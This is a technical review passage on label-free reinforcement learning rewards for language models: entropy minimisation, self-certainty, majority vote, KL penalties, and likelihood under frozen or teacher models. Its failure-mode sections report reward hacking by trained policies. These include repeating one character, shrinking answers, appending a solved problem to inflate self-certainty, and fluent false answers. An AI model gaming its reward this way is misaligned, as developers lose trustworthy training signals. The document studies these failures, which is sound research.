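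He and colleagues trace the idea to Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2004 used entropy minimisation for semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The classifier's loss is the NLL of the labels plus the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled examples. With two classes, that entropy is 0.69 nats for an example on the boundary between them and close to zero for one far from it. Minimising the entropy therefore pushes the boundary into the gaps between clusters of examples, which helps if each cluster belongs to a single class. The labels are still necessary, because a classifier can reach zero entropy by confidently putting every example in the same class. The methods for language models drop the labels and minimise only the entropy.

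### Rewards built from confidence

The main confidence rewards differ in what they measure at each token and in how they combine those measurements. In the table, $T$ is the length of the answer and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The last column gives the contribution of a single position where the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Reward | Formula | One position in the example |
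|---|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}))$ | −0.94, whichever token the policy samples |
| Sequence log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | −0.36 for the likely token, −2.30 for the others |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | 0.7 for the likely token, 0.1 for the others |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}))$ | 0.43, whichever token the policy samples |
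| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 | None, since it scores whole answers |

Agarwal and colleagues tried the first two, using sums instead of averages. RENT, another method from 2025, uses the first. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty.

These rewards can score the same answer differently. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 99% and "8" a probability of 1%, but samples "8". The log-probability of that token is −4.6, so the sequence reward penalises it heavily. The entropy at that position is only 0.06 nats, so the token-entropy reward penalises the choice of "8" very little unless the model becomes less certain later in the answer.

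Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it barely changes when the model settles on one of two plausible tokens. If the model moves from an even split between two words to 99% on one of them, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and all other probabilities unchanged, self-certainty rises by only about 0.00003 nats. Halving the probabilities of all the other tokens would raise it by 0.69 nats. As a reward, self-certainty therefore mostly favours text in which the model has ruled out nearly the whole vocabulary, and puts little direct pressure on the choice between two ways to continue a proof.

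He and colleagues put most of these rewards into a common form. Each is an increasing function of

$$\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q^i, \pi^i), \qquad \sigma \in \{+1, -1\}$$

where $H(q^i, \pi^i)$ is the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution $q^i$ and the policy's distribution $\pi^i$, and $I$ is the set of positions or answers being averaged. For token entropy the anchor is the policy's own distribution, and for log-probability it puts everything on the sampled token. Both have $\sigma = -1$. Self-certainty uses an even spread as the anchor and $\sigma = +1$, so the policy earns more by moving away from it.

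### Sharpening

None of these anchors contains any outside information about which answers are right. To see what a policy learns from such a reward, take the simplest case, where the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model, $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ holds the policy near that model. The usual reweighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$ then gives

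$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. At $\beta = 1$ the exponent is 2, and the wrong answer's share rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At $\beta = 0.25$ the exponent is 5 and the share is 88%. At 0.04, the weight *DeepSeekMath* uses, the exponent is 26 and the share is more than 99.99%. If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have gained just as much.

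This derivation holds the reward fixed, whereas Agarwal and colleagues recompute it from the current policy. With $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the reward, the objective becomes

$$-(1-\beta)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

If $\beta$ is below 1, the first part is largest when the policy has no entropy, and the second is largest when it always writes the starting model's most probable text, so always writing that text maximises both. The KL penalty can therefore slow the collapse, but it does not stop it at any weight developers normally use. The optimum keeps some variety only when $\beta$ is above 1, where it is the starting model's distribution raised to the power $\beta/(\beta - 1)$ and renormalised.

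The most probable text may not contain the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, through six different solutions with a probability of 10% each. The other 40% of the time, it gives the same wrong answer in the same words. Squaring these probabilities gives the six right solutions a total weight of 0.06 and the wrong one 0.16, so after normalization the wrong answer's probability rises from 40% to 73%. Using a majority vote as the reward avoids this because all six right solutions are rewarded equally. With $\beta = 1$, it would raise the right answer's probability from 60% to 80%.

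He and colleagues prove that repeated training on the majority vote also makes the policy certain of one answer. Each update moves the policy towards a distribution that raises the probability of every text with the majority answer by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to all other texts. If the majority never changes and every update makes some progress, the probability of the majority answer converges geometrically to 1. The policy keeps the different ways of writing that answer and loses every other answer. In a check on four problems with 1,024 samples each, the majority answer's share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

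On the training questions, majority-vote training can at best match the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. Supporters can reply that a majority vote is often much more accurate than a single answer, and that sharpening may also improve answers to other questions.

### Gains without an answer key

Agarwal and colleagues tested three ways of lowering entropy without labels:

- EM-FT samples answers from the model and uses their token-level entropy as the loss.
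- EM-RL uses negative entropy or log-probability as the only reward in reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty.
- EM-INF leaves the weights alone and adjusts the logits at each step of generation to lower the entropy.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL did about as well as GRPO and a similar algorithm, which both used 60,000 labelled examples, and beat them on LeetCode programming problems and two mathematics benchmarks, Minerva and AMC. EM-FT also beat both on LeetCode and Minerva. With EM-INF, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or exceeded GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, using a third of the compute needed to sample several answers and take a vote. EM-INF changes no weights, so it cannot have taught the model anything. When its adjustments are small, the most likely token stays the most likely, so the effect is close to sampling at a lower temperature,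 which makes unlikely tokens rarer.

Agarwal and colleagues found that entropy minimisation brought no improvement on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality. The gains in mathematics were also smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, which they suggest is less capable in the subject to begin with.

The most economical version uses a single question. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained 13,440 models in all, to average out the randomness of individual runs. Their procedure has three steps:

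1. Sample several answers to each question in a pool, and choose the question on which the model is most inconsistent, sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
2. Sample 64 answers to that question and compute the average token-level entropy.
3. Differentiate it and update the weights, for ten steps in total.

The example question is how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. After ten such steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. Its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on 129,000 questions also averaged 51.1%, but it started from a different base model.

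The method relies on labels slightly more than Gao and colleagues suggest. Training uses none, but choosing the question requires knowing which samples are right. The answer listed for the sail problem, 12.8, is also slightly wrong, since the exact value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Results varied by up to a factor of two between random seeds with identical settings, and Gao and colleagues preferred a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because its greater variance gave higher peaks, so a typical run would probably do worse than the reported one.

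The gains also depend heavily on the starting model. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.6% to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. For a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, it fell from 44.1% to 39.1%. Gao and colleagues conclude that entropy minimisation reshapes the model's distribution without teaching it anything new. Results from training past the tenth step support this, since entropy kept falling but accuracy fell too.

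Qwen models may have seen the test problems during pretraining, in which case sharpening would only bring out memorised answers. A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this concern with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data without those problems, and still reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming.

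Raising entropy can produce a similar gain, which complicates the case for lowering it. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* starts from an earlier finding that an entropy bonus, with no reward for right answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on MATH500. That model is smaller than the one Gao and colleagues used, and Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to maximise entropy eventually collapses. Still, if a short period of either kind of training helps, lower entropy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One suggestion, cited by He and colleagues, is that the early gains come from learning the right output format. Raising or lowering entropy could plausibly break a bad habit such as failing to finish an answer properly.

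### Intuitor

Intuitor is the most thoroughly tested of these methods. It is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the reward for a right answer. Zhao and colleagues trained several models on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset and compared the results with ordinary GRPO, which used the known answers to the same problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests predicting a program's output. Neither appeared in training.

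| Qwen2.5 model | Training | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 3B | GRPO with answers | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| 3B | Intuitor | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 7B | None | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| 7B | GRPO with answers | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| 7B | Intuitor | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| 14B | None | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| 14B | GRPO with answers | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
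| 14B | Intuitor | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

Intuitor roughly matches GRPO in mathematics without using reference answers. Zhao and colleagues also argue that it transfers better to programming, because it rewards the whole text and not only the final answer. The 3-billion-parameter model's results support this on both programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. With the two larger models, the advantage disappears on LiveCodeBench and is about four points on CRUXEval. Intuitor also improved a model outside the Qwen family, raising the mathematics accuracy of OLMo-2, whose training data is public, from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO.

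Much of this improvement seems to come from ability the models already had. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 61.8% in mathematics after only ten steps, slightly above its final score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school word problems, but it initially wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. Learning to respond to the prompt probably explains most of that gain. But not every reward has this effect, since random rewards severely degraded the 3-billion-parameter model in the same setup.

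Zhao and colleagues also combined self-certainty with a reward for right answers, which is the closest they came to using it as an auxiliary term. Averaging the two advantages gave 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% from GRPO alone. One pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO gave 67.2%, against 64.4% for two passes of GRPO. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped after entropy minimisation, while entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning steadily lowered accuracy. A confidence reward therefore looks more useful as a warm-up than as a permanent term, though the evidence comes from a few small models.

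### How confidence rewards fail

Every confidence reward has some text that scores well without answering the question. Zhao and colleagues found a different example for each of the rewards they compared with self-certainty:

- With negative token entropy, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt. After a long run of one character, the next is almost certain, so each repetition brings the average entropy closer to zero. The 3-billion-parameter model first matched Intuitor's peak, but then its answers grew longer and its accuracy declined steadily.
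- With the raw log-probability of the whole answer, the 3-billion-parameter model's answers quickly became shorter, as a summed score encourages, and its accuracy dropped.
- With the average log-probability per token, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became longer instead and training destabilised.

Self-certainty avoided these failures in the main runs but not in every setup. When a frozen copy of the starting model computed the scores, the policy learned around step 100 to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty, and accuracy collapsed. When the current policy computed the scores, training stayed stable. Training also collapsed when self-certainty was differentiated as a loss, and when the learning rate was tripled on the 7-billion-parameter model. It isn't obvious why self-certainty should be immune to repetition, since a model that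 is sure of the next character gives very little probability to everything else. The main runs on mathematics lasted only 58 to 117 steps, so they may have ended too early to show a slow decline.

He et al. ran longer tests, in which every method declined. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, comparing a majority-vote reward with a reward for correct answers. At first the majority-vote reward did as well or better on three competition benchmarks. Later the policy's answers matched its own majority vote more and more often, while both its accuracy and the accuracy of the reward fell. They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five confidence rewards, and nearly all settings eventually degraded. Combining the most stable settings only postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

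The five rewards failed in much the same ways as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Sequence probability led to very short answers, and the two averaged rewards (token entropy and log-probability) led to repetition. Self-certainty and the majority vote held up best and declined gradually. He and colleagues say the majority vote held up well because it scores final answers, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing individual tokens.

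He and colleagues also trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Two problems changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, so confidence training rarely corrected the model on the problem it was training on.

### Small datasets and early collapse

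Sharpening can still help on other questions. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. Two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. These were the same two that had become right when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. But the result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that training on a single question can improve scores on whole benchmarks.

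Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the dataset. He and colleagues used the majority vote on between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained for 600 steps each time. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more, and repeats with different random seeds gave the same result. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises the answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour. In one test, scores on two competition benchmarks rose even though the majority was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems.

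He and colleagues therefore recommend confidence rewards for test-time training, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. Training on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition raised accuracy on those problems and on a second competition, without a collapse. The method is safe only in a narrow sense, however. In the extreme test, the model kept its general ability but became certain of the wrong answer to nearly every training problem. In test-time training, those are the problems the model has to answer, so training does real harm when the majority answer is wrong early on. A partial remedy is to leave out doubtful questions, as *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) does when the sampled answers differ too much or too little.

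Finally, He and colleagues use the collapse itself as a measurement. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote reward falls below 1%. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. Measuring the collapse took 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs. A developer could use this measure to choose a base model before doing the full run.

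The sample has only seven models. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues also say the measure needs no known answers, but they define reward accuracy as agreement with the reward that known answers would give. A developer without known answers would need some other sign of collapse, such as a sudden change in answer length.

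## The case for rewarding text that a fixed language model finds likely

A policy rewarded for its own confidence can raise that reward by assigning high probability to nonsense, because training changes the same model that does the scoring. Scoring the output with a frozen language model prevents this, because the policy can't change that model's weights. The frozen model has learned what ordinary writing looks like, so the argument is that output to which it assigns high probability should still be language.

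Negative log-likelihood (NLL) separates language from noise. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, gave human-written web text a perplexity of 12.4, or about 2.5 nats per token. Random tokens from its vocabulary of about 50,000 would average at least 10.8 nats. A penalty on NLL therefore discourages garbled output. The fixed model needs no labels and only one pass over each answer, and it can score sentences that nobody has written before, which training on human text cannot do.

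### A translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) ran an early test with two small translation models. The first translated a French sentence into an English message, and the second translated the message into German. Each had learned its half of the task from transcripts of TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on captions of about 30,000 photographs, with French captions as input and German captions as the target.

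The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The second model learned at the same time to predict the German from whatever message it received. Nothing in this setup requires the message to be English. To keep it English, the researchers added the log-probability of the message under a separate language model, $p_{LM}$, which had learned from English text:

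$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\text{message})$$

Some runs also included an image term. A retrieval model, which matches captions to photographs, scored how well the message fitted the photograph that the French caption described.

Drift is easy to measure in this game because every photograph also has an English caption, which the models never saw in joint training. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's short word sequences match those of a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores for joint training are averages of three runs.

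| Training | Text the language model learned from | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | – | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | – | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, task reward only | – | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With images | – | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language model | Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With language model | MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With language model | Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 27.60 |
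| With language model | All three | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| With language model and images | Wikipedia | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With language model and images | MS COCO captions | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| With language model and images | Flickr30k captions | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| With language model and images | All three | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training with the task reward alone improved the German but cut the English score by more than half. Adding the likelihood term recovered between 62% and 86% of that loss. It also improved the German, perhaps because the second model had learned from real English and could use that knowledge only when the messages resembled it.

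A scorer trained only on captions did better than one trained on both captions and Wikipedia. Performance got worse when the researchers gave the reward for each word instead of once per message. They suspect that the model being trained then optimized too much for the frequent likelihood reward and too little for the task.

### Likely words with the wrong meaning

The messages trained with the likelihood term were less like English than their NLL suggested. Their NLL was slightly lower than that of messages from runs that also used images, yet they were further from the human captions. They overused common words and often contained quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions. On the development captions, Lee and colleagues counted 2,438 different tokens with the likelihood term, compared with 2,867 before joint training and 3,046 in the human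 captions. In one example, the caption described an old man in a black jacket, and the message mentioned the man and the jacket but left out the colour and ended in stray quotation marks.

Words also changed their meaning. In one run with only the task reward, the first model wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption said "child". The second model had learned to translate "punk" back into the German word for child, so the pair lost no reward. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often when they added the likelihood term, and not at all when they also added images. A language model that sees only the message gives "a punk sitting on a rock" a little less likelihood than the same sentence with "child", because "punk" is the rarer word but the sentence is still ordinary English.

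Images give the reward some information about the message's intended meaning. Alone, they raised the English score only from 12.38 to 14.20, and they added only 1.1 to 2.0 points on top of the likelihood term. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, but their test compares sentences from one run of each method, so it doesn't account for variation between runs.

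A length limit and an entropy bonus also helped, alongside the likelihood term. The researchers capped each message at the length of the French sentence because the first model otherwise tended to send the same token over and over. They also included the entropy bonus in their objective, and it turns out to matter a great deal.

### The entropy inside the KL penalty

A KL penalty against a reference model already contains a likelihood reward. Writing out the definition and separating the two logarithms gives

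$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]}_{\text{likelihood under the reference}} + \underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{entropy of the policy}}$$

Take the earlier frozen distribution over four tokens, (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), and compare three policies:

| Policy | Expected log-likelihood | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the second token | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
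| Copies the frozen distribution | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Spreads evenly over four tokens | −1.82 | 1.39 | −0.43 |

Likelihood alone favours the policy that always writes the same token, and entropy alone favours the even spread. Only the sum favours a copy.

The balance between the two parts is adjustable. With weight $\lambda$ on likelihood, weight $\alpha$ on entropy and a task reward $r$, the optimum is

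$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\lambda/\alpha} \exp\!\big(r(y)/\alpha\big)$$

If the likelihood and entropy weights are equal and there is no task reward, the policy copies the reference. If the likelihood weight is twice the entropy weight, the second token's share in the example rises from 70% to 94%. If it is ten times the entropy weight, the policy almost always writes that token. Lee and colleagues' objective also combined task reward, likelihood and entropy, but they measured entropy token by token and searched for the weights separately, so nothing kept the likelihood and entropy weights in balance. Too high a likelihood weight relative to entropy would produce the overuse of common words that they observed.

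With both weights equal to $\beta$, the optimum is the familiar one for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) both prove this by rewriting the objective as a single divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

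$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that makes the last divergence zero, which is $\pi^*$. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the reference is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is right 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 94% at $\beta = 0.2$.

The formula also shows how the penalty preserves the model's language. Two answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, so training doesn't shift probability toward the more predictable of two right answers, as a pure likelihood reward would. An answer that is very improbable under the reference can still become the more likely one if its reward is high enough. A reward gap of 1 offsets a difference of $1/\beta$ nats in reference log-probability. At *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, that is 25 nats, equivalent to five tokens that are each 5 nats more surprising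 than usual. At *DeepSeek-R1*'s weight of 0.001, it is 1,000 nats, or 200 such tokens. These figures ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards, but a penalty as small as *DeepSeek-R1*'s lets a reasoning model move far from the reference.

### A prior and its evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a belief about what text is like before considering the task. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ acts as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. Training approximates the posterior by searching for a distribution close to it among those the network can represent.

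On this view, a language model trained without a KL penalty would degenerate even under a perfect reward. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy writes only that text, however good the others are. Better exploration would not help, because the collapse comes from the objective. Korbak and colleagues also point to Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. It does about as well as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. They conclude that the good results come from the divergence and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework.

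That conclusion is too strong for tasks such as competition mathematics, where users would notice little loss if a policy always wrote one correct proof. Korbak and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, replying that a full distribution also represents the model's uncertainty and allows a majority vote over samples. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$. Nor does it explain why, in experiments with human feedback, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

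The explicit penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same KL distance from the starting model, training with a penalty yields a higher proxy reward than training without one, but no higher true reward, so stopping early works about as well. Still, Lambert describes KL distance from a reference model as the regulariser in most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026.

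### Why low perplexity is not quality

A likelihood reward can be harmful because the most probable text isn't good text, as Holtzman and colleagues showed. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens and scored the results with the same model. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations (16 here) and looks for the most probable one overall. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens that together have a given share of the probability (95% here). The last column counts passages that end in a phrase repeated at least three times.

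| Text | Perplexity | NLL per token, nats | Stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

If the reward were equal to the log-likelihood, greedy and beam-search text would score about 2.1 nats per token higher than human writing. Over 200 tokens the difference is more than 400 nats, so a task reward would need a large weight to offset it.

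Repetitive text scores well because each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. A policy that maximises average log-likelihood therefore gains by repeating itself in a loop. A policy that maximises total log-likelihood can do even better by writing nothing. With 64 or more candidates, beam search on GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt.

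Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps shifting to less probable but more informative words. They doubted that larger models with the same training would change this. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports a related bias. A model's most likely next tokens included about 40% fewer distinct tokens than the human text. Common tokens appeared too often and rare ones too seldom, much as in the translation game.

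Human text has higher perplexity than repetitive loops and lower perplexity than incoherent text. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) call these two failures the boredom trap and the confusion trap, and control sampling to keep the output near a chosen perplexity. A training reward can copy part of this idea by penalising NLL only above a cap, because constant pressure towards lower NLL moves a policy out of the confusion trap and then into the boredom trap.

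### Reward against perplexity

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, using GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model had to continue a film review as positively as possible. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and a token-level KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

| Model | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
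|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised training on reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

With the penalty, perplexity rose by 1.6 instead of 9.7, but sentiment improved only about a third as much. Much of the lost gain was probably of little value, since a classifier is easy to fool with effusive nonsense. However, perplexity is only a rough measure of such nonsense. The supervised model, which had learned from real reviews, had worse perplexity than the policy trained by PPO with the penalty. Perplexity was also computed with GPT-2, which gives an advantage to any method that keeps the policy close to GPT-2.

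The KL penalty did harm on two other tasks from the same benchmark, where the reference model was weak. One task asks for a sentence that uses a given set of words and the other for a description of a table, and the pretrained model could do neither. The penalty pushed the policy towards nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Ramamurthy and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the model on examples of the task and using the result as the reference. These models are small and old by current standards, but the problem does not depend on size, because the penalty favours answers to which the reference gives high probability, even when those answers are bad.

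### Cross-model entropy

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, go further and make another model's likelihood the entire reward. They reason that a capable model will find good answers unsurprising. A policy that grades itself may reinforce its own mistakes, whereas a model from another family has at least partly different ones. Their method changes only the reward in GRPO:

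1. The policy samples eight answers to a prompt.
2. A frozen "verifier" from another model family computes the log-probability of every token in each answer. The two models split words differently, so the software divides these values according to how many characters the tokens share.
3. At each position, the software subtracts the average of the eight scores there and divides by their standard deviation. The result is that token's advantage.
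4. GRPO updates the policy as usual.

The third step compares tokens at the same position in different answers, such as the fortieth token of each, even if the answers have nothing in common by then. That must add a good deal of noise. But it also weakens the incentive to start a loop, a benefit that Gorbett and Shirazi don't mention. Each token's advantage depends only on its own score, so the policy gets no credit for making later text more predictable.

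What remains is a pull towards the verifier's most likely next token at every position. Gorbett and Shirazi show that, for a whole-answer version of the reward with verifier $\pi_\phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_\phi(y)] = -H(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

The paper describes the method as a form of reverse-KL training "up to a generator-entropy term". That term keeps a policy varied, but here it has the wrong sign, so raising the reward lowers entropy as well as the divergence. The paper names a KL penalty against the starting policy as a safeguard against drift towards the verifier, but the penalty's weight was zero in the experiments. The protections in force were GRPO's clipping, a frozen verifier and a short run of one pass over 5,000 prompts.

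Within those limits, the method worked on several models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The language models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared answers to 805 everyday requests. The table gives win rates in percent, counting each tie as half a win. The opponent in the last two columns is the developer's own tuned version of the same model.

| Starting model | Trained model against starting model | Starting model against developer's version | Trained model against developer's version |
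|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, pretrained | 71.4 | 23.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained | 55.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, pretrained | 61.2 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 61.4 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 53.3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 52.5 | – | – |

The OLMo result matters most for the claim that the reward can replace human preferences, because the developer's version was trained on preference data. Gorbett and Shirazi say their model matches it. Their model narrowly lost the head-to-head comparison, with a win rate of 44.0%, but the two were nearly level against a third model, with win rates of 36.2% and 37.6%. The gains on the two instruction-tuned models are small enough that chance could explain much of them, as a win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.

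Varying the verifier helps show where the improvement comes from. With Qwen2.5 0.5B as the policy, a verifier with random weights still produced a 55.8% win rate over the starting model. A frozen copy of the policy's starting weights produced 63.0%, and the largest verifier from another family produced 70.0%. So about two thirds of the largest verifier's gain above 50% was available without outside knowledge, through the same kind of sharpening that confidence rewards produce. The other third is the best evidence that a second model adds something. RENT, which rewards the policy's low entropy, reached only 58.0% from the same starting point.

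Some of the trained models' answers were fluent but false. Asked for the capital of Australia, the untrained version of one model answered correctly in a single sentence. The trained version also said Canberra, but then called it the country's largest city and placed it on the northern coast, with over 3 million people. Another trained model worked through an equation in the usual steps, reached "0 = -10", and concluded that x = 0. Each sentence resembles what usually comes next in such an answer, and the reward measures that resemblance. Gorbett and Shirazi did not see the models collapse towards the verifier's habits, but they acknowledge that they did not train long enough to rule it out.

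### Likelihood from a teacher

On-policy distillation keeps the entropy part that cross-model entropy leaves out. A student model writes answers, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, scores each token. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) gives the reward as

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Averaged over the student's samples, this is the negative KL divergence of the student from the teacher. A student that could represent the teacher perfectly would do best by copying its distribution, including how often it loops. So if the teacher almost never loops, the student should almost never loop either.

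Several experiments from 2026 contradict that expectation. In one setting from *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student gained 5.2 points of accuracy, but 99.4% of its answers reached the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers reached the limit, and none contained severe repetition. In another setting the student gained 16.2 points with no severe repetition, so the failure depends on the pair of models. *SWE-OPD* (2026) describes a similar collapse in GLM-4.5-Air, where repetition rose sharply while the training loss kept improving. That loss used only the top few tokens at each position, which may have contributed, but a Qwen student improved under the same loss.

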